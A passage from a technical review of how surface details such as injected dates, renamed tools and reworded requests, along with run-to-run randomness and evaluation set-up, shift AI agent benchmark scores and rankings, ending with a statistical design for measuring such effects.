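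The two benchmarks also differ in how much a misunderstanding affects the result. Rabanser and colleagues point out that an airline agent has few valid actions, so a reworded request usually leads to the same tool calls. On GAIA, a slightly different reading can lead to a different web search and different pages. An airline agent can also ask the simulated customer what they meant, while a GAIA agent has to give a short answer that matches the answer key. But rephrasing hurt some models much more than others on the same GAIA tasks. Altered content alone does not easily explain this, because every model received the same altered requests.

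### Useless information and missing information

Xu, Han and colleagues reported much larger losses in *AgentPerturb* (October 2026). They tested ten models on 25 tasks from each of two agent benchmarks. APEX-Agents covers work in banking, consulting and law, and Toolathlon covers tasks across many software applications. The average score fell from 70.3 to 55.0 on APEX-Agents and from 25.0 to 18.4 on Toolathlon, relative losses of 22% and 26%.

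These averages cover 12 kinds of change, and most of them are not surface details. The researchers perturbed four parts of the agent's input: the user's request, the written procedures, the earlier conversation and the descriptions of tools. They perturbed each part in three ways:

| Type of change | Example | Is it a surface detail? |
|---|---|---|
| Redundant | 300 words of backstory before the request | Usually |
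| Missing | A number needed for a calculation disappears from the agent's notes | No |
| Incorrect | A tool's description falsely limits which files it can read | Usually not, though this type also includes typos and changed capitals |

Missing information changes the task even when the correct answer stays the same, because the agent now has to ask for the information or find it elsewhere. In one case, the agent had to calculate how much value an acquisition would add, which was (17.1 − 4.5) × 466, or about 5,872 million dollars. The researchers deleted the 17.1 from the agent's notes but left it in a slide deck that the agent could open. The agent did not look for it and answered 4.5 × 466, or 2,097 million. This is a serious failure, but the test does not measure sensitivity to irrelevant details.

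Only the redundant type is relevant to that question. The researchers compared the three types for five of the models, averaging over the four parts of the input. On APEX-Agents, redundant information hurt performance most. On Toolathlon, missing information hurt it most, mainly when the user's request lacked something the agent needed. Useless text can therefore hurt an agent's performance more than missing information, at least in long professional tasks with many documents.

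Even the redundant type includes some changes that could mislead a careful reader. In one of the paper's examples, an obsolete review procedure appears beside the current one, and in another, an old deployment request follows the real one. A person who received both might ask which one applied. Long backstories and unrelated small talk are clearly irrelevant, but Xu and colleagues did not report results for them separately.

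Separate results for invented tools are available for one model, Tencent's Hunyuan 3. Adding a tool that did not exist lowered its score by 4.3 points over 23 cases, or one more failed task. Replacing a tool's description, often with a false one, lowered the score by 21.1 points over 19 cases, or four more failed tasks. The samples are too small for a firm comparison, but a false description is plausibly worse because it causes no error message, so the agent has no sign that anything is wrong.

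Chance affects all of these results because each model ran each version of a task only once. A score of 70% on 25 runs has a standard error of about 9 points if every task is equally hard. All of a model's comparisons also share one baseline, as in the experiment with fifteen years. The overall loss is too large and too consistent to be luck, since all ten models scored lower on both benchmarks, but the figures for individual models are less certain.

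### Renamed tools and rewritten descriptions

Developers often choose the names and descriptions of tools arbitrarily. In *ToolRobustBench*, Zheng, Wu and Chang (2026) measured the effects of changing them. They tested seven models on 48 requests that each need a single tool call, so the test is closer to a single-turn benchmark than to a full agent task. The tools run locally and always return the same result for the same input.

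In one request, a user wants to get from a hotel to an exhibition by metro and asks for the route, "not just the time". The model must choose the tool that calculates a route instead of the similar one that estimates travel time. This is easy when the tools are named "calculate_route" and "estimate_travel_time". If the names are internal codes, the model has to rely on the tools' descriptions.

Average success over the seven models changed as follows:

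| Condition | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Original tools | 97.9% |
| Renamed tools | 93.0% |
| Rewritten descriptions | 92.7% |
| Similar tools made harder to tell apart | About 90% |

The average loss of about 5 points for new names and descriptions hides a difference between mild and severe changes. The table below gives results for all three kinds of tool change combined:

| Model | Original | Light change | Medium change | Heavy change |
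|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100.0% | 100.0% | 97.2% | 93.1% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 100.0% | 100.0% | 97.2% | 90.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 100.0% | 100.0% | 92.4% | 85.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 95.8% | 98.6% | 87.5% | 80.6% |

Light changes, such as a different but readable tool name, had almost no effect. Heavy changes made names opaque and descriptions vague, which removed information the model could have used. Heavy changes still count as surface details under the definition used here, because the correct tool call stays the same, but a new employee would also make more mistakes with such tools.

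About 89% of the failures after these changes began with the model choosing the wrong tool. Zheng and colleagues then put a plain alias next to each altered name and retested GPT-5.4 mini on 30 of the tasks. Its successes rose from 21 to all 30, so it had failed only because it couldn't tell from the new names which tool was which.

A 5-point loss on single calls could become larger or smaller in a full task. If an agent made ten calls, each with an independent 5% chance of going wrong, and could never recover, it would fail about 40% of its tasks. But an agent that picks the wrong tool usually sees an unhelpful result and can try another. The new formats on τ-bench included renamed tool parameters, and their high ratios suggest that mild renaming does little harm over a whole task.

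One result in *ToolRobustBench* seems to contradict those ratios. Success fell to 46% when the fields in a tool's result were renamed, reordered or nested differently. The difference probably comes from the grading. In τ-bench, an agent only needs to understand the result and act on it, whereas in *ToolRobustBench* the model has to reconstruct the expected result from the altered one, and the grader compares it with a fixed answer. A model could understand a renamed field and still fail if it kept the new name.

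Adding distracting context to the user's request also caused many failures. It was the hardest of the four changes that Zheng and colleagues made to requests. Together, the four changes lowered success to 77.3%. However, some distractions included a second goal, so the drop overstates the effect of merely useless context.

### Are more capable models less sensitive?

A more capable model should lose less on a given benchmark, even if prompt changes disturb it just as much. Suppose a change cuts the odds of success on each task by a fifth. A model that passes 50% of the time drops to 44%, while one that passes 95% of the time drops only to 94%, because fewer of its tasks could go either way. On a harder benchmark, the stronger model would have more such tasks and would lose more.

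Most of the agent evidence points in the same direction. In tests by Rabanser and colleagues, the latest models generally handled rephrasing somewhat better, and larger models were usually more robust than smaller ones. The cap may explain part of this difference, because chance lowers weaker agents' ratios more. In *AgentPerturb*, the three most capable models (Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3) lost an average of 8% of their score on APEX-Agents, compared with 27% for the other seven. On Toolathlon, the losses were 17% and 35%.

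Xu and colleagues compared robustness with a general index of model capability and found no statistically significant correlation. From their published figures, the rank correlation is about 0.3 on APEX-Agents and 0.4 on Toolathlon, where 1 would mean that the two rankings match exactly. With only ten models, it would have to reach about 0.65 to be significant, so the result is compatible with either no link or a fairly strong one. The result also covers all 12 kinds of change together, and a model could be good at asking for missing information but bad at ignoring useless text.

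Relative losses are unreliable when the baseline is low. GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.8-Max both scored 7.1% on the perturbed Toolathlon tasks, but GLM-5.2 passed four of the 25 original tasks and Qwen3.8-Max passed three. Because of that one-task difference, their relative losses were 56% and 41%.

The most striking evidence against a link with capability comes from two DeepSeek models. V4 Pro and V4 Flash differ by one point on the capability index, but on APEX-Agents V4 Pro fell from 84.0 to 80.3 and V4 Flash from 88.0 to 47.0. The researchers inspected every case in which V4 Flash passed the original task and failed the changed one, and found only ten on APEX-Agents, which is hard to reconcile with such a large drop. If runs were scored only as pass or fail, a 41-point drop over 300 runs would require about 120 such cases. The benchmark gives partial credit, which could explain the discrepancy,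 but only if the model lost credit on most tasks without failing them outright.

In the single-turn tests by Kostić and colleagues, larger models lost more points on MMLU when synonyms replaced the original words. The correlation between size and loss was 0.84, and the team concluded that larger models can be more fragile. But a model that already scores near chance can't drop much further. Llama 3.2 with 1 billion parameters scored 25.7% on the original questions, about what guessing would achieve with four options, and lost only 0.9 points.

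A fairer comparison subtracts the 25% that a model would get by guessing and asks what share of the remaining score it lost:

| Model | Original score | Loss with synonyms | Share of above-chance score lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 (4B) | 66.0% | 9.7 points | 24% |
| Qwen3 (30B) | 77.2% | 8.4 points | 16% |
| Qwen3 (235B) | 85.5% | 9.4 points | 16% |
| Llama 3.2 (3B) | 58.0% | 7.0 points | 21% |
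| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 62.8% | 8.1 points | 21% |
| Llama 3.3 (70B) | 80.4% | 9.3 points | 17% |

On this measure, the larger Qwen and Llama models were less sensitive. Google's Gemma 3 models showed no clear trend, with losses of 18% to 20% for sizes from 1 to 27 billion parameters. On SQuAD and AMEGA, larger models lost fewer points even without the adjustment. The MMLU result is therefore poor evidence that larger models are more fragile.

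*ToolRobustBench* found that models with better overall results did not always do better with altered tools. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was best on both measures. But the larger DeepSeek V4 Pro did better overall than V4 Flash, yet passed 92.6% of requests with altered tools, compared with 95.8% for Flash. The difference is small for a test built on 48 requests, but it means that a developer who upgrades to a stronger model cannot assume it will cope better with a renamed tool.

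## How the effects compare with differences between models

A surface detail can change every score on a leaderboard without changing the order of the models. If new tool names lower every model's score by five points, the ranking stays the same. The order changes only when the detail affects some models more than others.

Terminal-Bench, a benchmark in which agents do programming and system administration by typing commands, has revised its tasks several times, with both results. Buchanan, Linderman and Re, in *Benchmarks as Software*, found faults in 28 of the 89 tasks in version 2.0 and fixed them. The scores of 19 agents rose by up to 12 points, but the old and new rankings had a correlation of 0.958. (Even so high a correlation means that a typical agent moved one or two places.)

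Terminal-Bench's change from version 3.0 to 4.0 affected agents unequally. When version 3.0 was released, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 34.4% and Claude Fable 5 scored 33.8%. Version 4.0 dropped eight tasks, revised about 20 and changed the time and memory limits. On Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 4.0* leaderboard, Fable 5 has 44.5% and GPT-5.6 Sol has 37.3%. These revisions changed the tasks themselves rather than surface details, but a surface detail can also reverse the order of two models or change the gap between them.

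### The chance of a reversal

Suppose one model is truly g points better than another, and a surface detail shifts each model's score by a random amount. If the shifts are independent and follow a normal distribution with standard deviation s, the difference between them has a standard deviation of s√2. The weaker model comes out ahead with probability

Φ(−g / (s√2)),

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. For s = 1 point:

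| True gap | Chance of a reversal |
|---|---|
| 0.5 points | 36% |
| 1 point | 24% |
| 2 points | 8% |
| 3 points | 1.7% |
| 5 points | 0.02% |

If the two models' shifts have correlation r, √2 becomes √(2(1 − r)), so a detail that moves both scores equally never reverses the models' ranking. For dates, it is reasonable to assume the shifts are independent, because Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found no common pattern across models in their single-turn tests.

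The formula becomes simpler if both models have the same churn c on a test of n items and their switches go in random directions. Then s√2 equals √(c/n), the standard error from the discussion of churn. With the median single-turn churn of 6.6% between two plausible dates, the gap at which a reversal has a 5% chance depends on the size of the test:

| Number of items | Gap with a 5% chance of reversal |
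|---|---|
| 50 (as in the airline tasks) | 6.0 points |
| 96 | 4.3 points |
| 285 | 2.5 points |
| 1,319 (all of GSM8K) | 1.2 points |
| 14,042 (all of MMLU) | 0.4 points |

Agent benchmarks often have fewer than 100 tasks, so they are among the benchmark sizes in this table that are most vulnerable to date effects, unless the date changes a much smaller share of results in agent tests than in single-turn tests.

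### The MMLU ranking of June 2024

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues illustrate the effect with the top five models on MMLU, a single-turn test, under two consecutive dates:

| Model | Score with no date | Rank, dated 26 June 2024 | Rank, dated 27 June 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss (120B) | 83.3% | 2 | 1 |
| Qwen3-Next (80B) | 82.6% | 1 | 2 |
| gpt-oss (20B) | 79.8% | 3 | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 (70B) | 79.4% | 5 | 3 |
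| Phi-4 (14B) | 78.1% | 4 | 5 |

Each model's score without a date falls within the range of its scores over the year, so it is a fair estimate of the model's usual score. The standard deviation of the smaller Llama 3.1's scores was about a quarter of their range. If the same ratio holds for these five models, their standard deviations are between 0.4 and 0.9 points.

With two different standard deviations, s√2 becomes √(s₁² + s₂²). By this formula, the top two models have about a 25% chance of appearing in the wrong order on any one date. The chance is 35% for gpt-oss (20B) and Llama 3.1, which are 0.4 points apart, and 0.3% for Qwen3-Next and gpt-oss (20B), which are 2.8 points apart. No model crossed the 2.8-point gap when the date changed from one to the other.

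If two dates act independently, the top two models swap places between them 37% of the time, so a new leader is unremarkable when the top two are this close. Using all 14,042 MMLU questions instead of about 285 would reduce the chance of seeing the top two in the wrong order from 25% to about one in a million, assuming switches go in random directions.

### The date and other sources of variation

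To compare the date with other influences, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues ran the smaller Llama 3.1 on MMLU while changing one thing at a time. The table gives the coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean) and converts it to points:

| What changed | Versions tested | Coefficient of variation | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | Every day of 2024 | 0.78% | 0.52 points |
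| Wording of the system prompt | 6 | 0.78% | 0.52 points |
| Order of the answer options | 5 | 0.75% | 0.50 points |
| Batch size | 8 | 0.61% | 0.41 points |
| Numerical precision | 3 | 0.52% | 0.35 points |
| Type of graphics processor | 3 | 0.48% | 0.32 points |

Changing the user's location in the system prompt also had an effect of about the same size as changing the date.

The team concludes that the date matters more than batch size, precision or hardware, but the evidence for this ranking is weak. A standard deviation calculated from three values has a standard error of about half its size, and one calculated from eight values has a standard error of about a quarter of its size. One question out of 285 is worth 0.35 points, so the values in the last two rows of the table are each equivalent to about one question.

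Zahran and colleagues found that in single-turn tests, changing the date by one day switches about as many answers as changing the batch size (4.2%). This seems to conflict with the order above, but Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues compared dates from across a whole year, and randomly chosen dates switch more answers (6.6%).

The spread of scores grows with the square root of churn, so based on Zahran and colleagues' figures, changing the date should spread scores √(6.6/4.2), or 1.25, times as much as changing the batch size. In the first study, the ratio was 0.78/0.61, or 1.28. The two results are compatible, though agreement this close is partly luck because the samples are small.

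When a researcher reruns an open model in the same set-up, the batch size, precision and hardware stay the same, unlike an injected date. The provider of a commercial model controls all three, and the batch size may change with traffic.

### Repeated runs of the same agent

An agent's score varies from run to run even when the test stays the same. The best measurements of this come from *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, which tested three models, each in two harnesses at two temperatures. Each of these 12 set-ups ran ten times on 500 programming tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark built from real software faults, for a total of 60,000 task attempts. The standard deviation of a single run's score was between 0.7 and 1.8 points, with a median of 1.5.

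In one task, an agent at temperature 0 had to improve a class called Paginator. Two runs produced the same first 93 tokens. Then one continued with "Let me search" and looked in a specific file, while the other continued with "Let me check" and searched the whole directory. Only the run that searched the whole directory solved the task.

At the median standard deviation, detecting a true difference of 5 points with 80% probability takes two runs of each agent, detecting 2 points takes nine, and detecting 1 point takes 36. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns that these figures apply to this kind of benchmark and that evaluators should measure the variation in their own tests.

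Results from other agent benchmarks are similar:

- *EarthRecord* (2026) had agents answer 226 questions about satellite images three times each. The six leading models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, had mixed results on 5% to 12% of the questions, which implies a standard deviation of 0.8 to 1.4 points for a single run. GPT-6 Luna had mixed results on 44%, which implies 2.6 points.
- *AgentLens* (2026) ran the same coding agent five times. Its overall quality score had a standard deviation of only 0.94 points out of 100, although 16 of the 32 test cases passed in some runs and failed in others.
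- *SaaS-Bench* (2026) describes an expense-reimbursement task on which an agent using a Qwen model scored 0.80 in one run and 0.10 in another.

The leading agents' scores in *EarthRecord* vary less mainly because these agents nearly always succeed on most questions. On a harder benchmark, there would be more tasks that they complete only some of the time, so their scores would vary more.

Some choices that evaluators make when they set up a test have much larger effects than chance. The results from *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* include an example with the harness R2E-Gym:

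| Model | Recommended temperature | Temperature 0 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE-preview | 34.4% | 19.2% |
| Qwen3 (32B) | 23.9% | 22.3% |
| Devstral 2 | 34.9% | 35.4% |

DeepSWE-preview beats Qwen3 by 10.5 points at the recommended temperatures but loses by 3.1 points at temperature 0. Changing the harness has an even larger effect. With a simpler harness called nano-agent, Devstral 2 scored 63.5% and DeepSWE-preview 31.4%, but their scores were almost equal with R2E-Gym, the harness in which DeepSWE-preview was trained. Unlike surface details such as the date, temperature and harness change the agent itself, but a leaderboard that omits them can mislead readers more than a changed date would.

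### Why repeated runs don't remove a date effect

Averaging several runs reduces the variation between them, but if all the runs share one date, the effect of that date stays in the average. Let σ be the standard deviation between runs and m the number of runs per agent. The chance of a reversal is then

Φ(−g / √(2(s² + σ²/m))).

The table below uses a true gap of 2 points and the median run-to-run variation of 1.5 points. The surface effect of 1 point is only an assumption, since nobody has measured the real figure for agents:

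| Runs per agent | Reversal chance with no surface effect | Reversal chance with a surface effect of 1 point |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17% | 22% |
| 9 | 0.2% | 10% |
| Unlimited | 0% | 8% |

With one run per agent, chance already causes many reversals, so the surface effect hardly matters, but with nine runs the surface effect causes nearly all of them. The date therefore matters little in quick tests and more in careful tests that run on a single day.

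### Memory limits in coding tests

The performance of an agent that writes and runs programs also depends on the computer it uses. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* reports that the company's scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0 did not match the official leaderboard. Anthropic's system shut down a task as soon as the agent exceeded the recommended memory, whereas the leaderboard's system allowed the agent to exceed it briefly.

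Anthropic then ran the same Claude model in the same harness under six resource limits, from strict enforcement of the recommended amounts to no limit at all. Removing the limits raised the score by 6 points. The gain had two causes:

| Change in resources | Tasks that ended in a technical error | Effect on score |
|---|---|---|
| From the recommended amount to three times as much | Fell from 5.8% to 2.1% | Too small to distinguish from chance |
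| From three times as much to no limit | Fell from 2.1% to 0.5% | Rose by almost 4 points |

Up to three times the recommended amount, the extra memory mostly prevented crashes in tasks the agent would have failed anyway. Beyond that, it made new solutions possible. In a task on fitting a statistical model, some agents began by installing a large set of data-science packages. Under tight limits, these agents ran out of memory before writing any code, while agents that coded the mathematics themselves could continue.

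A generous memory limit is more than a surface detail because it gives the agent more ways to solve a task. Anthropic found that more resources helped all the Claude models it tested, but by different amounts. Only the differences between those gains could change the models' ranking.

The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, whose tasks need less memory. Over 227 tasks with ten runs each, increasing the memory fivefold raised the score by 1.54 points. Anthropic also noticed that scores varied with the time of day, perhaps because the model responds more slowly when traffic is heavy, but it did not measure this. Tests run on different dates may also run at different times of day and under different loads, so an apparent date effect could come from the infrastructure.

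Anthropic advises scepticism about leads of less than 3 points unless the evaluators have documented and matched their set-ups. Terminal-Bench used Anthropic's method to choose the resources for version 4.0, and leading models now rarely run out of time.

### Gaps between agents

On the 26 airline tasks that remain after Princeton removed the faulty ones from τ-bench, the three most accurate of 13 agents score 83.1%, 80.8% and 78.5%. Rabanser and colleagues ran each task five times, so each score comes from 130 trials. Treating the trials as independent gives standard errors of about 3.5 points. Allowing for tasks that had the same result in all five runs lowers them to between 2 and 3.5 points. The first agent's 4.6-point lead over the third could easily be due to chance. The weakest agent scores 32.1%, which is 51 points below the first, and that difference is too large to be explained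 by chance or by any surface effect measured on plausible dates.

Terminal-Bench 4.0 has a similar pattern with more recent models. Snorkel AI's leaderboard gives these results for its 66 tasks:

| Agent's model | Score | Stated margin |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 64.8% | ±3.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 61.8% | ±2.9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.2% | ±2.8 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 58.2% | ±3.1 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 57.9% | ±3.8 |
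| Gemini 3.7 Flash (last of 23) | 11.2% | ±2.4 |

According to the leaderboard, the margins come from variation between runs, but it does not define them. The scores are multiples of 1/330, which suggests five runs of each task. With that many runs, the margins are too wide to be standard errors, so they are probably 95% intervals or the standard deviation of a single run. Either way, the standard error is about 1.5 points.

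A gap as large as the 3 points between first and second place would then arise by chance 10% to 20% of the time if the two agents were equally good. The order of the third, fourth and fifth agents is almost no evidence of which is better. Opus 5.5's lead of 6.6 points over GPT-6 Astra is too large to be due to chance, but the two used different harnesses, which may explain part of it.

Artificial Analysis' *Terminal-Bench 4.0 Benchmark* page now lists Kimi K3.1 Pro first with 67.2%, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon with 65.2% and GPT-6.2 Astra with 64.1%. These leads are again small enough that a second set of runs could reverse them.

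Two evaluators rank one pair of models in opposite orders on the older Terminal-Bench 2.1. Vals AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1* (2026) page puts GPT-6 Astra at 87.3% and Claude Fable 5.1 at 85.0%, a difference of two tasks out of 89. Artificial Analysis' *Terminal-Bench 2.1* page puts Fable 5.1 ahead, at 91.4% to Astra's 89.9%. A different harness, a different effort setting or chance could each explain the reversal.

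Scores can rise over time by far more than any of these gaps. On Tier 4 of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems from the research group Epoch AI, the best score was about 5% in July 2025. In September 2026, QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* reported that GPT-6 Astra had reached 97.6% on a revised version. By comparison, the largest difference between two plausible dates in the single-turn studies was 24 points, for one small model on one benchmark.

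### Easy questions and consistent answers

Models can also differ more in consistency than in average success. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy. In one question, the model sees a neon sign and has to name the colour of the third letter in each word. The test is single-turn, and its questions form 136 families of four closely related prompts.

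The best five models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. Their average fell to 86% when a model had to answer every related prompt in a family correctly across repeated tries. Much of that drop follows from the scoring, because one wrong answer fails the whole family. If a model gets 3% of its answers wrong and each family needs four right answers, up to 12% of the families can fail. The drop therefore doesn't show that one wording is harder for the models than another. The stricter score also combines repeated tries with different prompts, so it can't isolate the effect of a surface detail.

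The best five models were within about 2 points of each other on a single try but ranged from 80.5% to 92.4% on consistency. Consistency fell much further in the weaker models. In Kelly and colleagues' comparison of 12 models, nearly all could solve every family at least once in four attempts, but their consistency ranged from 18.6% to 92.4%. A company choosing an agent for unsupervised work would miss most of this difference if it only checked whether the model can solve the task.

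About 73% of the wrong answers involved visual perception, so the result is more relevant to agents that read screens than to those that work with text.

### Decisions that a surface detail can change

On agent benchmarks with fewer than 100 tasks, a lead of 2 or 3 points is weak evidence that one model is better than another, and changing the date in the prompt may be enough to reverse the ranking.

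Irrelevant prompt details can also change whether an agent passes a threshold. Only the agent's score varies here, so the chance that it lands on the wrong side of the threshold is Φ(−g/s), where g is the distance between the agent's long-run score and the threshold, and s now includes all sources of variation. If s is 2 points, an agent with a long-run score of 79% has a 31% chance of meeting an 80% requirement. If the developer tests the agent on three different days and keeps the best result, the chance rises to 67%.

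Regression checks that rerun only tasks an agent has already passed can make the agent look worse when it isn't. If a changed prompt detail gives each of 50 such tasks an independent 2% chance of failing, at least one will fail 64% of the time. A developer who blocks every update that fails a task would often block updates that did no harm.

A plausible change of date shouldn't affect the choice between an agent that scores 83% and one that scores 32%, or the conclusion that models have improved greatly at mathematics. But even a large gap can be interpreted safely only if both agents ran in comparable set-ups. Devstral 2, for example, had a 32-point lead in one harness and a half-point lead in another.

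## Designing a test for surface sensitivity

No experiment has yet cleanly measured how much the date changes an agent's score, but designing one is not difficult. An evaluator could, for example, test whether the simulated date affects an agent's success on the 50 airline tasks, and could test the effect of a tool name or a reworded policy in the same way.

### Checking each version of the task

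The evaluator first decides which dates to include. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026), a tutorial on using language models as raters, calls this kind of choice substantive rather than technical, because it determines what the result applies to. Dates within a few years of the original cover what an agent in use will encounter, while a date in 1924 mainly tests how it handles an odd setting.

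Each version must keep the task solvable and its correct outcome unchanged. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) checked this for single-turn questions altered with typos, padding and paraphrases. A language model judged 100 examples of each type of change on each benchmark, and three experts labelled 35 examples of each of the riskiest types. The altered question kept all the crucial information in 99.8% of the judged cases.

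Agent tasks allow a stricter check, because code can replay the reference solution in the shifted files and confirm that the grader accepts it. In the τ²-bench experiment, this check would have exposed the missing flights in task 21. But in nearly half of the airline tasks, the reference solution changes nothing in the database, so a replay would succeed even if every flight had disappeared. For those tasks, the evaluator can run the same searches on both versions, change the dates in the shifted results back to the originals, and compare the two sets.

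### Conditions, order and comparisons

A sound experiment needs more than an original and a shifted version:

| Condition | Purpose |
|---|---|
| Original files | Gives the baseline |
| Original files, run again | Shows how much results vary when nothing changes |
| Zero shift | Reveals errors made by the date-changing code |
| Several shifts by multiples of 364 days | Measure the effect of the date and keep the weekdays |
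| Policy clock moved four hours, bookings unchanged | Confirms that the test can detect a change that matters |

The τ²-bench time ablation lacked both a zero shift and a second baseline. The zero shift may not require trials. If the code works, the files it produces should be identical to the originals, which a file comparison can check. Trials are necessary only if the files differ in a way that might matter, such as the order of the flights.

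The last condition is a positive control, because it makes the 21-hour-old ticket too old for an uninsured customer to cancel. An agent that still cancels isn't using the date, so its stable score under other dates would be weak evidence of robustness.

Every condition should use the same tasks, so that differences in difficulty cancel out. The evaluator should run each task once under every condition, in random order, before starting the second round, so that a change at the model's provider isn't mistaken for a date effect. Any injected date must stay fixed throughout.

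Before the first trial, the evaluator should write down the dates, the number of trials, the rule for excluding faulty tasks and one main comparison. A good choice is to compare the per-trial success rate under the original date with the average rate over eight randomly drawn shifted dates. The evaluator can then compare individual dates, correcting for the number of comparisons.

### Metamorphic testing

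Software engineers call this kind of check metamorphic testing. It examines how a program's outputs relate to each other, so it works even when nobody knows the correct output. For example, a tester who doesn't know the sine of 37° can still check that a program returns the same value for 143°. The rule that connects the two cases is called a metamorphic relation.

*ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2025) applies the method to agents by comparing end states instead of text. Each relation pairs a change to the request with the end state that should result. In one task, the agent must book the cheapest flight from London to Paris on 5 January 2026 for Bob. The two flights cost 500 and 300, and the grader checks that Bob has a confirmed seat on the cheaper one. A reworded request should lead to the same booking. If every date moves by a year, the booking should move by a year too, which is the same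 condition that defines an irrelevant change.

The relations include changing the date format and switching between "tomorrow" and a calendar date. Either change can easily alter the task. If Bob's date of 5 January is written as 05/01/2026, an American would read it as 1 May, and "tomorrow" is equivalent to a calendar date only if the agent knows today's date.

Gupta tested GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, both released in 2024, on 20 tasks in scheduling, travel, customer support and online shopping. Each model ran in two agent designs, with and without simulated tool faults, and attempted each version twice. That gives 160 runs per model at each level of rewording:

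| Model | Original requests | Heaviest rewording tested | Additional failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 96.9% | 88.1% | 14 |
| GPT-4o | 95.0% | 88.8% | 10 |

If the 160 runs were independent, a drop as large as Gemini's would have a p-value of about 0.003. But each task accounts for eight of the runs, so two tasks that became much harder could explain all 14 extra failures. The heaviest level also added distracting information and corrections partway through the request. An agent that misses a correction has failed to follow an instruction, which is different from being sensitive to wording. The new date formats always appeared alongside synonyms and reordering, so the experiment can't isolate their effect.

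de Zarzà, de Curtò and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Invariance in Agentic AI*, used a design with better controls, although the test was single-turn and involved no tools. Seven models each solved 19 science and mathematics problems in eight versions. One version repeated the problem unchanged, six changed its wording, order, length or setting, and a "contrastive" version added a comparison with another scenario or a common mistake. This last version was a control that could alter the meaning, and it lowered the average score of every model.

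The team called a response stable if its score differed from the original's by less than 0.05. Qwen3 with 30 billion parameters had the highest share of stable responses, at 79.6%, and gpt-oss with 20 billion had the lowest, at 27.0%. All the published rates are multiples of 1/152, and 152 is 19 problems times eight versions, so the rates seem to include both the unchanged problem and the contrastive control. Comparing each reworded version with the unchanged one would be more informative, because each version ran only once, with random sampling.

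The scoring is a bigger weakness because it measured how similar a solution's text was to a reference text, and a solution with the wrong final number can share nearly all its words with the right one. A limit of 1,024 tokens may also have cut off models that reason at length, such as gpt-oss. In De Zarzà and colleagues' own figures, the 120-billion-parameter version of gpt-oss was stable in 64.5% of cases, more than twice as often as the smaller version, although they conclude that larger models are often less stable.

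### Separating the date from chance

A simple model splits each result into five parts:

score = average + task + date + task-by-date + run.

| Term | Meaning in the airline test |
|---|---|
| Average | The agent's success rate over all tasks and dates |
| Task | Some tasks are easier than others under every date |
| Date | A date raises or lowers success on all tasks together |
| Task-by-date | A date helps with one task and hurts with another |
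| Run | The same task under the same date passes once and fails once |

The date term can be close to zero while the task-by-date term is large, as in the single-turn studies of injected dates.

Separating the task-by-date term from the run term requires repeated trials of each task at each date. With only one trial, a changed result could come from either. Romanou and colleagues ran each altered question once and found that differences between versions of the same question accounted for up to half of the variance in a model's results. They describe this as an upper bound because it includes ordinary variation between runs. The run term is zero in single-turn tests whose answers repeat exactly.

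Churn gives a quick way to do the separation. Let V stand for the variance of each term. For results scored 0 or 1, and trials that are otherwise independent,

churn between two dates = 2(V_date + V_task-by-date + V_run)

switches between two trials under one date = 2V_run.

The variance due to the date is half the difference between the rate at which results switch between dates and the rate at which they switch between repeated trials under the same date. If those rates are 24% and 20%, the run term has a variance of 0.10, and the two date terms (date and task-by-date) have a combined variance of 0.02. To separate the two date terms, the evaluator averages the results over all tasks for each date. If these averages vary more than the task-by-date and run terms predict, some dates give better results than others overall.

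In agent tests, the variance between repeated runs is often large. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues, 2025) ran GPT-4o with web search 64 times on each question in GAIA. On the hardest questions, about 70% of the variance came from differences between runs of the same question. For GPT-5 on the easier levels, the share was about a quarter. *EVA-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for voice agents, reports more variance between runs than between scenarios on all nine of its measures.

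*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) extends the statistical model with terms for temperature, the language model and the grader, and treats each agent harness as another version of the prompt. In its single-turn test on MMLU, four prompt wordings gave accuracies from 83.9% to 85.3%, and the prompt terms made up only 2.7% of the variance. That figure is a share of the uncertainty in the benchmark's average, while the "up to half" in *Brittlebench* is a share of the variation in individual answers, so the two aren't directly comparable. *Brittlebench* also used harsher changes, such as typos and merged words.

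### These 50 tasks or new ones

A date effect on these 50 tasks may not appear on a new set. Suppose a new date turns five tasks from certain failures into certain passes and leaves the other 45 unchanged. The score on these 50 rises by exactly 10 points. For new tasks of the same kind, the estimated gain has a standard error of 4.3 points and a 95% confidence interval of roughly 2 to 18 points, because another set might contain more or fewer tasks that the date affects.

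*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends treating a benchmark's questions as a random sample from a much larger population, because people usually care about the skill rather than the particular questions. Wang agrees for most benchmarks and criticises Terminal-Bench's error margins for covering only the variation between runs. An exception is a set of questions that matter in their own right, such as famous open problems or the tasks that a company's agent must always pass.

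The two questions need different calculations. For the existing tasks, an evaluator can resample the trials within each task and leave the set of tasks alone. *PhysDesignBench* (2026), a benchmark of engineering design, gives an interval of this kind: 0.305 to 0.326 for an average score from three runs of Claude Sonnet 5.5. To generalise to new tasks, the evaluator must count tasks rather than trials. The simplest method is to average the trials for each task and date, subtract one date's average from the other's, and calculate

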